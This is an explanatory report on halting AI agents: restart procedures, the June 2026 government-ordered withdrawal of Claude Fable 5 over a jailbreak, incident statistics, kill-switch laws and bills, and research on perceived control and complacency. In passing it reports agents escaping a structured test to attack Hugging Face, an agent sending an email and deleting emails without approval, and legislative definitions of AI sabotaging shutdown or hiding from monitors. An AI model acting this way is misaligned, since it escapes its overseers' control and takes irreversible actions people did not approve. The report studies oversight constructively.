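Before repairing an agent, staff should copy its logs, messages, instructions and list of unfinished work, because rebuilding a machine can erase them. They should also keep a record of what happened after the stop command. Cruise's remote centre received a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging that followed. Koopman writes that the contractors there seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

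After a stop, staff have to find out what state the system is in. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a refinery in Washington State where a storm cut the power in November 1998 and left a drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. The next day, the bottom of the drum felt cool and sensors on the outside read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. Workers opened it, and hot vapour burst into flames and killed six people. Only the oil near the walls had cooled, and the rest would have needed weeks to cool. After a similar interruption in 1996, an internal team had recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but nobody had completed them.

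A dashboard that shows no activity can mislead in the same way if it tracks only the agent's own activity. CSB recommends a safety review before restarting after an emergency shutdown, and written procedures for the restart. It cites an industry estimate, based on 1992 data, that safety incidents are five times as frequent during startup as during normal operation.

Approval to restart should depend on evidence that someone has fixed the problem. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the ban in November 2020, when they specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez points out that they had set no date for its return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. OpenAI's restart in July 2026 went worse because its agents had a new message board within about a day.

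Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who can approve a restart, since technical staff know how to disconnect the system and business staff know what an interruption affects. For the invoice agent, the approvers would need to confirm that every payment matches the bank's records, that no old jobs remain in the queue, and that the repaired agent passes a test on the invoices that caused the trouble. The agent could then restart with a low payment cap and return to its normal limits over several days, much as Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in stages.

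## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Being able to stop a system is different from having the authority to stop it. In July 2026, Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's servers, but it had no authority over the tests that were running them. A court may have the authority to order a shutdown but no means of carrying it out.

Perez breaks the problem into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. These are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the steps, anyone present may press it, a trapped person is enough evidence, and recognising one takes no expertise. For an AI model with millions of users, the developer and the government may disagree about nearly all the answers, as they did in June 2026.

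### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also offered a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by subject, diverted anything touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

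At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

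The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by June 26. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Perez reports that Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the bypass that prompted the order.

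Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, but full access took 19 days to return. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directive set conditions for lifting the controls.

The stop was also much broader than the order, since it cut off American users as well as foreign ones. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks for users. Such checks would allow a narrower stop, but companies would have to collect identity documents from many people. Nationality was arguably the wrong criterion, since an American can misuse a bypass as easily as a foreigner. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and the government may have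 used them because it had no law written for stopping a dangerous model.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government described only one possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models.

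This account comes from the company that stood to lose most from the order, and the government disclosed no specific finding that could be used to check it. The new classifier is some evidence that the bypass was real and that Anthropic could block it, but not that the bypass was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted it to rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed. Executive Order 14,409, issued earlier that month, deals with the risks of advanced AI but does not state who may order a halt. In the same month, OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, on the basis of voluntary agreements. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government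 standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

The June dispute was about authority and evidence, since nobody doubted that Anthropic could withdraw its models. To find out whether that is typical, Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every incident using definitions he had fixed beforehand. He settled their disagreements by rules set in advance and decided the contested cases involving agents or physical harm himself. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. The figures here come from the second version of his paper, dated October 4, 2026.

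In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete did not count as having stopped it. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

- companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases;
- government agencies ordered a halt in 58;
- courts did so in 41;
- platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34;
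- a technical cut-out inside the system worked in 32.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but there was a legal or technical gap. He called the gap legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, and technical if somebody would have had to build the technology.

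Critics had documented errors and racial skew in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, but no institution had been set up to review and suspend it. That gap was legal, but others are technical. In 2016, a Tesla drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and no technology then available would have stopped the car in time.

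| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The two halves of the table sort the same 632 incidents differently. They suggest that new legal powers would help most with harms such as fraud and biased scoring, while for physical harms and agents, someone first has to build a working way to stop the system.

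However, this result is weak evidence about software agents, such as one that pays invoices. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents, and only six of the 30 agents that lacked the technology were software agents. Each system's level of autonomy was also among the things the two coders agreed on least.

The number of legal gaps is large partly because of one coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content as legal gaps because he judged that what was mainly missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But he also recorded that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably class many of these cases as technical.

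The two language models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and corrected five.

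The 80% figure also doesn't measure how often AI systems in general go unstopped, because this database, like the collections that Wang and colleagues searched, rarely records a stop that worked in time. The finding that institutions do most of the stopping may be biased in the same way, because court orders are on the public record, while there is little to report when a cut-out works within a second.

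### What existing laws require

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something. All seven are enacted laws or regulations, though some of the provisions he counted are not yet in force.

| Law | Who may or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, national authorities and the European Commission, each with different powers | The system in use, or its sale |
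| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | The service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers after a serious incident, and state agencies when necessary | The system, temporarily or through a recall |
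| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content, and regulators may suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct it | The content or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers that discover a major security threat, and regulators | The service or some of its functions |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content | That customer's use |

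The EU provision closest to a kill switch is Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a stop button that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to build in the button, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns the people who may press it. No public authority has the power to press the button or order someone else to. The Act does not define "safe state", so it is unclear whether an agent halted with half its payments sent would comply.

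Article 26(5) also obliges deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it according to the instructions may present a risk. This is difficult to judge because deployers generally cannot inspect the model, and the provider writes the instructions. Perez contrasts deployers with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but employ engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. A deployer that finds a problem must notify the provider and the authorities, but it can suspend only its own use, not that of other customers.

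Public authorities in the EU act against a dangerous AI system mainly by requiring the company to withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can demand the same for a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a product with a persistent defect but are too slow for an agent that is causing damage now, because a national authority may give the company up to fifteen working days to act. Nobody has a duty to confirm that the system has stopped running.

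None of the laws in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on, and none requires the companies behind an agent to help one another stop it. Perez compares this to the response to the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in 2008. Security companies, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain the worm, and a participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

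The United States has no law that allows an authority to halt a running AI system because it is dangerous. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. But neither law specifies what the office that receives a report must do with it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, recommends internal controls and audits and does not mention halting a system. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a new model, but not for stopping one already in use.

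### The bills before Congress

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. Two later bills in Congress differ on who has the power to decide on a shutdown.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu's office, 2026). *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), the sponsor's text from ten days earlier, applies to AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

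Such a company would have to be able to stop the model producing outputs, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
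- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

After determining that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

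The bill would have improved on the June directive by requiring the government to have a listed reason and giving Anthropic a defined route of appeal. A demonstration that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have been a covered incident. But the bill does not limit export controls, so the government could presumably still have used those.

The definition of loss of control is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would cover a model that pursued a trivial unintended goal, and only the requirement that the response be proportionate would limit what the department could order. The bill may be too narrow in another respect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, and most of them used an unreleased model that had presumably earned no revenue. The company could therefore argue that the bill did not apply, although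 the government could reply that the test ended when the agents got out. The department could also widen some definitions, since the bill requires it to update them every year.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks,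 which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

The objection blocked only the shortcut, and the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way. By early October, Congress had not enacted any law on stopping AI systems, and the Kill Switch Act was with a House subcommittee.

### Whether a government should hold the switch

The main argument for letting a government order a stop is that a company bears most of the loss from stopping its own product, while other people may bear much of the harm if it keeps running. A company may therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Ted Lieu's office, quotes him calling it "imperative" that the federal government have clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. A government can also give orders to several companies at once, which matters when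 different companies own an agent's model, servers and tools.

The June case also supports passing a law, because the government stopped two models without one. A law could at least require the government to give its reasons and let someone review them.

The main argument against letting officials order a stop is that they may stop the wrong thing, or stop it for the wrong reason. They know less about a model than its developer does, and much of what they know comes from the developer. The government could also threaten to switch off a widely used service run by a company that has displeased it. Even a justified order would disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong, a concern TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises about the House bill.

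A government would also often be too slow to order a stop. When OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which company to send an order to. Perez similarly argues that catastrophic harm may unfold before a court or agency can assemble the evidence it needs.

These objections are strongest against giving the government sole control of the switch, which neither bill proposes. The people running an agent need the authority to stop it immediately, without asking permission. A government order is more useful as a backstop when they refuse to stop the agent or control only some of the parts that have to stop.

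Perez proposes a backstop that would reach further than the House bill. It would let the responsible agency order cloud companies and model hosts, as well as developers, to interrupt a specified activity to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also set out the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that the company has met them. Recipients would need a way to check that an order is genuine.

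## Why a stop control makes people accept hands-free operation

A stop control is mainly a safety measure, but it can also affect whether people are willing to use a system. Someone who would otherwise refuse to let an agent pay invoices unattended may agree once they know they can halt it. Psychologists would explain this partly by perceived control, a person's belief, correct or not, that they could change or end what is happening.

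A stop control could make people more willing to accept hands-free operation in three ways. It may lower the stress of waiting for something to go wrong and limit the loss people imagine. It also lets them try a system briefly and learn how it behaves. Experiments support the first explanation best, although most of them used noise, electric shocks or other unpleasant events rather than machines people had chosen to use.

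The second explanation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1% chance that an invoice agent will go wrong on any given night, and that it would lose $50,000 if it ran until morning. Her expected loss is $500 a night, so she will not run the agent unattended if it saves only $100 of staff time a night. If she then gets a stop button on her phone and expects to catch any fault before it has cost $2,000, her expected loss falls below $20 and the agent looks worth running. The agent is as likely to fail as before, but she now expects a failure to do less damage. That estimate is right only if she notices the fault in time, and she may not notice one at three in the morning.

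### The button that nobody pressed

In 1969 the psychologists Glass, Singer and Friedman published experiments in which people worked through bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. They told some participants they could end the noise by pressing a switch. People generally got used to the noise, but afterwards they gave up sooner on insoluble puzzles and missed more errors when proofreading. These after-effects were smaller among those who believed they could have stopped the noise.

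*Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (Klein, Faraday and colleagues, 2004) repeated the design with 62 adults, randomly assigned to three groups. Two groups solved problems for 25 minutes while loudspeakers played a burst of overlapping voices and office machines about once a minute, at more than 100 decibels. The experimenter told one of these groups that a button beside the chair would end the noise, but that she would prefer them not to use it. The other group had the button beside the chair too, but she did not mention it. The third group worked in quiet.

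The button would have ended the noise, but nobody pressed it. During the noise, the groups did not differ measurably in their work, heart rate or blood pressure. Afterwards, the researchers counted how many times each person attempted an impossible task, tracing a diagram without lifting the marker or going over a line twice. Women who knew about the button made more attempts than women who heard the noise but didn't know about the button, and about as many as women who had worked in quiet. Among men, knowing about the button made no difference.

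Because participants were randomly assigned to hear about the button or not, this is causal evidence that merely knowing of a stop control can reduce the after-effects of stress, at least in women. The evidence is not very strong, since each group had only about ten men and ten women. Blood pressure afterwards was lower in people who knew about the button than in those who did not, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It was also lower than in people who had heard no noise at all, which is hard to explain if the button only protected against the effects of the noise.

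In a 1980 review of research on the after-effects of stress, Cohen concluded that giving people more personal control reduces these effects, as does making the stress more predictable. An agent that announces what it is about to do might therefore provide some of the same relief as a stop button.

People decide whether to leave an agent alone before anything has gone wrong, so it is more useful to know how perceived control affects them while they wait than how it affects them afterwards. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience* (Buetti and Lleras, 2012) summarises older experiments on this. People who believed they had some control over a coming electric shock, loud tone or unpleasant picture were calmer beforehand, by both their own reports and physical measurements. Results during the event itself were mixed, and several studies found that control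 did not reduce the pain or stress people reported. But people who felt in control of a painful stimulus were willing to endure more of it.

If this carries over to AI agents, a stop control would make the waiting easier and lead people to accept more exposure to failure, but an actual failure would still be about as unpleasant as before.

### Real control and believed control

A working stop button usually gives people both real control and the belief that they have it, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

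Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, tested whether feeling in control of one thing makes people less stressed about another. Of 295 people they recruited online, 201 played a game in which they pressed a key to stop a spinning wheel in the right place. The researchers had set the wheel so that players would feel highly in control. The other 94 watched relaxing videos. Everyone then received instructions for a further task, either a well-known social stress test or a milder exercise about a recipe. Stress ratings rose by an average of 12.8 points among the players and 20.6 points among those who had watched the videos. When the researchers told participants that they would not have to do the task, stress fell by 20.0 points among the players and 13.9 points in the video group.

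The game probably caused this difference, but the feeling of control may not be the reason, because players were also active and had the satisfaction of winning. Fielder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate real control from felt control. Stopping the wheel also gave players no power over the task that followed, so the experiment shows that a feeling of control can carry over to a new situation, but not that a stop control makes that situation less stressful.

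Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, did separate the two. They gave 130 people repeated electric shocks and bursts of noise, and told all of them that pressing the right key when a shape appeared would end each round. This was true for only 50. For the other 80, the keys did nothing, and the researchers matched the length of their rounds to the first group's so that everyone had about the same amount of discomfort. Participants rated their control five times during the session.

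Real control made people feel less helpless. It also reduced the rise in negative feelings among women, but had no measurable effect on anxiety. These findings are causal because the researchers assigned the working keys at random.

Participants' sense of control often didn't match whether their keys worked. The researchers sorted people into three groups, according to whether their ratings of control stayed low, stayed at a medium level or rose. Of the 80 people whose keys did nothing, 38 (47.5%) fell into the medium or rising groups. Eight of the 50 with working keys fell into the low group, mostly because they had not worked out which key to press. People in the low group felt more helpless than the rest, and their mood generally worsened more, even after the researchers allowed for whether the keys worked.

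The findings about belief are correlations, since nobody assigned people to feel in control. The low group also endured slightly longer rounds, which could explain part of the difference. Neither believed nor real control had a clear link with anxiety. This counts against the idea that a stop control works by calming people, because worrying about what an agent might do seems closer to anxiety than to helplessness.

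Meier and colleagues also tried to raise the confidence of half the people whose keys did nothing. The researchers falsely told these people that they were among the 10% who cope best with difficult events, and asked them to recall three times they had coped well. This changed neither their confidence nor their reactions to the shocks. But in Klein and colleagues' experiment, one sentence about a button was enough to affect how long women persisted. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that a specific means of stopping something may help more than general reassurance.

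### Why adjusting is different from stopping

The best-known evidence that control makes people accept an automated system is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, for example of how well students would do on a test. They chose between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. How much they could adjust them hardly mattered. The researchers decided who could make adjustments, so this finding is causal.

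A stop button may not have the same effect as the ability to adjust a forecast, even though people seem to want some influence rather than a lot of it. Someone who raises a forecast from 70 to 72 keeps nearly all of the algorithm's work and adds something they know before the forecast counts. Stopping an agent means giving up the rest of its work and still having to deal with whatever it has already done. Adjusting a forecast also lets people take some credit when it turns out well. The closest equivalent to that adjustment for an AI agent would be editing an email it has drafted before it is sent.

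People may also accept a system for reasons that have little to do with being able to intervene. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) had people steer away from a moving cloud of dots. In some rounds people chose the direction themselves, and in others they had to follow the computer's choice. The researchers varied how often the computer was right and whether it showed its confidence. The 34 people whose results were analysed found the most reliable versions the most acceptable, although they couldn't overrule any of them.

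Showing people the computer's confidence increased their sense of control. The researchers measured this indirectly, by asking how much time seemed to pass between a key press and a sound, because the gap tends to feel shorter when people feel responsible for the result. So information alone may restore some of the feeling of control that automation takes away. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulator study in which people felt less in control as the automation did more of the flying. They also describe research in which computer assistance increased the feeling of control until the computer was doing about 90% of the work, and reduced it beyond that. Hands-free operation of an AI agent is probably past that point, which may be why people want a way to take back control.

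### Riders who tried the emergency button

People in the noise experiment had been asked not to use the button, but passengers on a driverless shuttle in Berlin had less reason to hold back.

*Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports on 119 people who rode an automated shuttle in ordinary traffic with a safety steward hidden on board. The riders gave interviews on the way and completed a questionnaire afterwards. On 28 of 62 test rides (45%), riders pressed the emergency button to see what the shuttle would do.

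This fits the third explanation, that a stop control lets people learn how a system behaves. Pressing the button on a slow shuttle does little harm and shows riders whether the button works, how sharply the shuttle brakes and what happens next. A rider who has seen the shuttle stop has more reason to rely on the button than one who has only read the label. Someone using an AI agent could similarly test the stop control by halting the agent while it sorts copies of files, before letting it work on the originals.

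The riders linked pressing the button to how safe they felt. They also mentioned the shuttle's low speed, its ability to detect objects, the other passengers on board and their general trust in technology. But these were their own explanations. The study did not compare shuttles with and without a button, so it cannot show how many people would have refused to ride a shuttle they could not stop, or whether those who tried the button trusted the shuttle more afterwards.

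### Tasks for which people want to be asked first

For some tasks, being able to stop an agent may not be enough. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to delegate five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted the Meta director's emails. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

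| Task | How well it succeeded | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

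All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see a preview. One of them had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for someone to review it.

When the agent checked the assignment, it only gave the students an answer, which they could verify before acting on it, whereas the email reached another person and nobody could take it back. The seriousness of the task does not explain why the students were content to let the agent check the assignment without asking, since submitting the wrong version could harm them more than a clumsy email.

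The tasks differed in several ways at once, and Pochampally and colleagues warn that they cannot tell which difference was decisive. The agent also did worse on the email task than on the others, which may account for some of the lost trust. The researchers did not vary whether the students could stop the agent, so the study is only indirect evidence about kill switches.

Still, the students' preferences fit the limits of a stop control, which cannot take back a sent email. A stop control should make people more comfortable with long tasks that go wrong gradually, but they would still want an approval prompt before a single irreversible action. Few people seem to want to give up control entirely. Of the 64 students who answered the recruitment survey, 6% preferred to delegate everything, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, and 33% preferred to do most of the work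 by hand with occasional help.

### What people do as they gain experience

The students used the agent for less than an hour, but data that Anthropic published in February 2026 on its coding agent, Claude Code, cover people with very different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval, so that it never had to ask permission, in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to a message), compared with 5% for new users.

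People who turned off approval prompts may have interrupted the agent more often because they now had to interrupt it to make corrections. This is a simpler explanation than a loss of trust, which would be odd in people who had stopped asking for approvals. Many of the interruptions were presumably ordinary corrections, such as pointing out that the agent was editing the wrong file, so the figures are of little use for understanding emergencies.

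This pattern is consistent with the idea that being able to interrupt makes people willing to give up approvals, but it is a correlation and could arise even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 1,000 people try the agent, of whom 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second are still using the agent a year later, 160 people with automatic approval remain and 240 without. The share of users with automatic approval has doubled from 20% to 40% only because the more cautious users left at a higher rate.

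People may also grant more autonomy because they have seen the agent do good work, or because approving commands is tedious. Both new and experienced users could interrupt the agent, so the data cannot show how many would have turned off approvals without that ability.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary only whether an AI agent has a kill switch and measure whether people then let it run hands-free. The noise experiments varied whether people knew of a stop button, but gave them no automated system to accept or reject. Dietvorst and colleagues measured acceptance, but varied people's freedom to make adjustments rather than the presence of a stop control. The shuttle riders and Anthropic's users had automated systems they could stop, but there was no comparable group without a stop control.

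Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same agent, the same task and the same information about the agent's error rate, and give a randomly chosen half a working stop button. The error rate must be the same for both groups because people also find reliable systems more acceptable. Participants would then choose between approving each action and letting the agent work alone, with some of their own payment at risk. If 40% chose hands-free operation without the button and 55% chose it with the button, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

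Additional groups could help separate the three explanations. One group could get a fixed limit on losses and no button. If this raised acceptance as much as the button did, the button would probably work mainly by capping the losses people imagine. Another group could try the button on a practice task first, which would show how much people gain from seeing it work. Stress ratings taken just before the choice would show whether the button calms people at all.

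The researchers should also record how often participants check on the agent after making their choice. If the button makes people willing to let the agent work alone but also leads them to stop watching it, they could lose more than they would have without the button.

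## When people rely on the switch more than it deserves

The manager who let an invoice agent run overnight expected to catch any fault before it had cost $2,000. If the switch works every time but she sleeps through half the faults, and each of those costs $50,000 by morning, her expected loss is $260 a night instead of about $20. The agent saves her only $100 a night, so she would have to catch more than five faults in six to come out ahead.

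### The illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) named this kind of mistake and defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that people would feel overconfident in games of chance that resembled games of skill, for example because they involved competition or choice.

*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) describes Ellen Langer's best-known experiment. People who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had received one at random wanted $1.96. All the tickets had the same chance of winning.

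Later research casts doubt on this explanation. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that having a choice rarely made them feel more likely to win unless it improved their odds. Langer's participants may simply have liked the ticket they picked, or expected to regret selling a winner.

People may also have had mistaken beliefs before they chose. Suppose 30% of people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they all take it and feel confident. If a computer assigns the tickets, only a third of them get it. The choosers then seem more confident as a group, although choosing changed nobody's mind. Monson and colleagues asked 3,064 people to estimate the chance that each of three identical boxes held a prize. About 22% gave unequal odds, whether they had chosen a box or the computer had assigned them one.

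So we can't assume that every button gives people an illusion of control. But a stop button differs from a lottery ticket because its owner has usually heard that it works and has rarely needed it. Meier and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks is a closer comparison, since nearly half the people whose keys did nothing still gave medium or rising ratings of their control.

### Why good automation leaves its supervisor unready

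Someone can understand exactly what a switch does and still fail to use it because they have stopped watching. Psychologists call this automation complacency, a decline in monitoring that often occurs after a machine takes over a task. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They also concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. This is a serious problem for hands-free operation, which people want largely so that they can do something else.

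Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a related problem in industrial control. Operators must check that the automation is working and take over if it isn't, but the better it works, the less practice they get. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that physical skills deteriorate without use and that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that unskilled supervisors also wouldn't know what to look for.

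Pressing a stop button takes no manual skill, so an operator who is out of practice can still do it. But Bainbridge noted that diagnosing a fault before a shutdown takes cognitive skill, which the button doesn't replace. For example, a clerk who has not processed an invoice for a year may no longer recognise a suspicious one.

Better automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a clerk watches an agent process 100 invoices a day. If the agent gets one in 50 wrong and she catches 90% of the errors, she misses one every five days. If the agent improves to one error in 10,000 but her attention slips and she catches only 10%, she misses one about every 111 days. The company would be worse off only if each missed error cost more than about 22 times as much as before. That could happen if the company trusted the agent's good record and let it handle much larger payments.

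### What the 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it was announcing and arguing for an automatic check that would replace most of these prompts by default on several plans.

The 97% approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but people may reject a plan because they want something else, so this does not show that they would spot a dangerous one.

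In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked only about 90%.

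The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this study.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

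Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who relies on a person to press stop. A permission prompt pauses the work and shows the user the command, whereas someone with a kill switch has to notice the trouble unprompted. If people refuse only about one in seven dangerous commands when prompted, they will probably miss even more while they are busy with something else.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That may work if there are few enough changes for people to read each one carefully.

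### Hands on the wheel for 25 seconds

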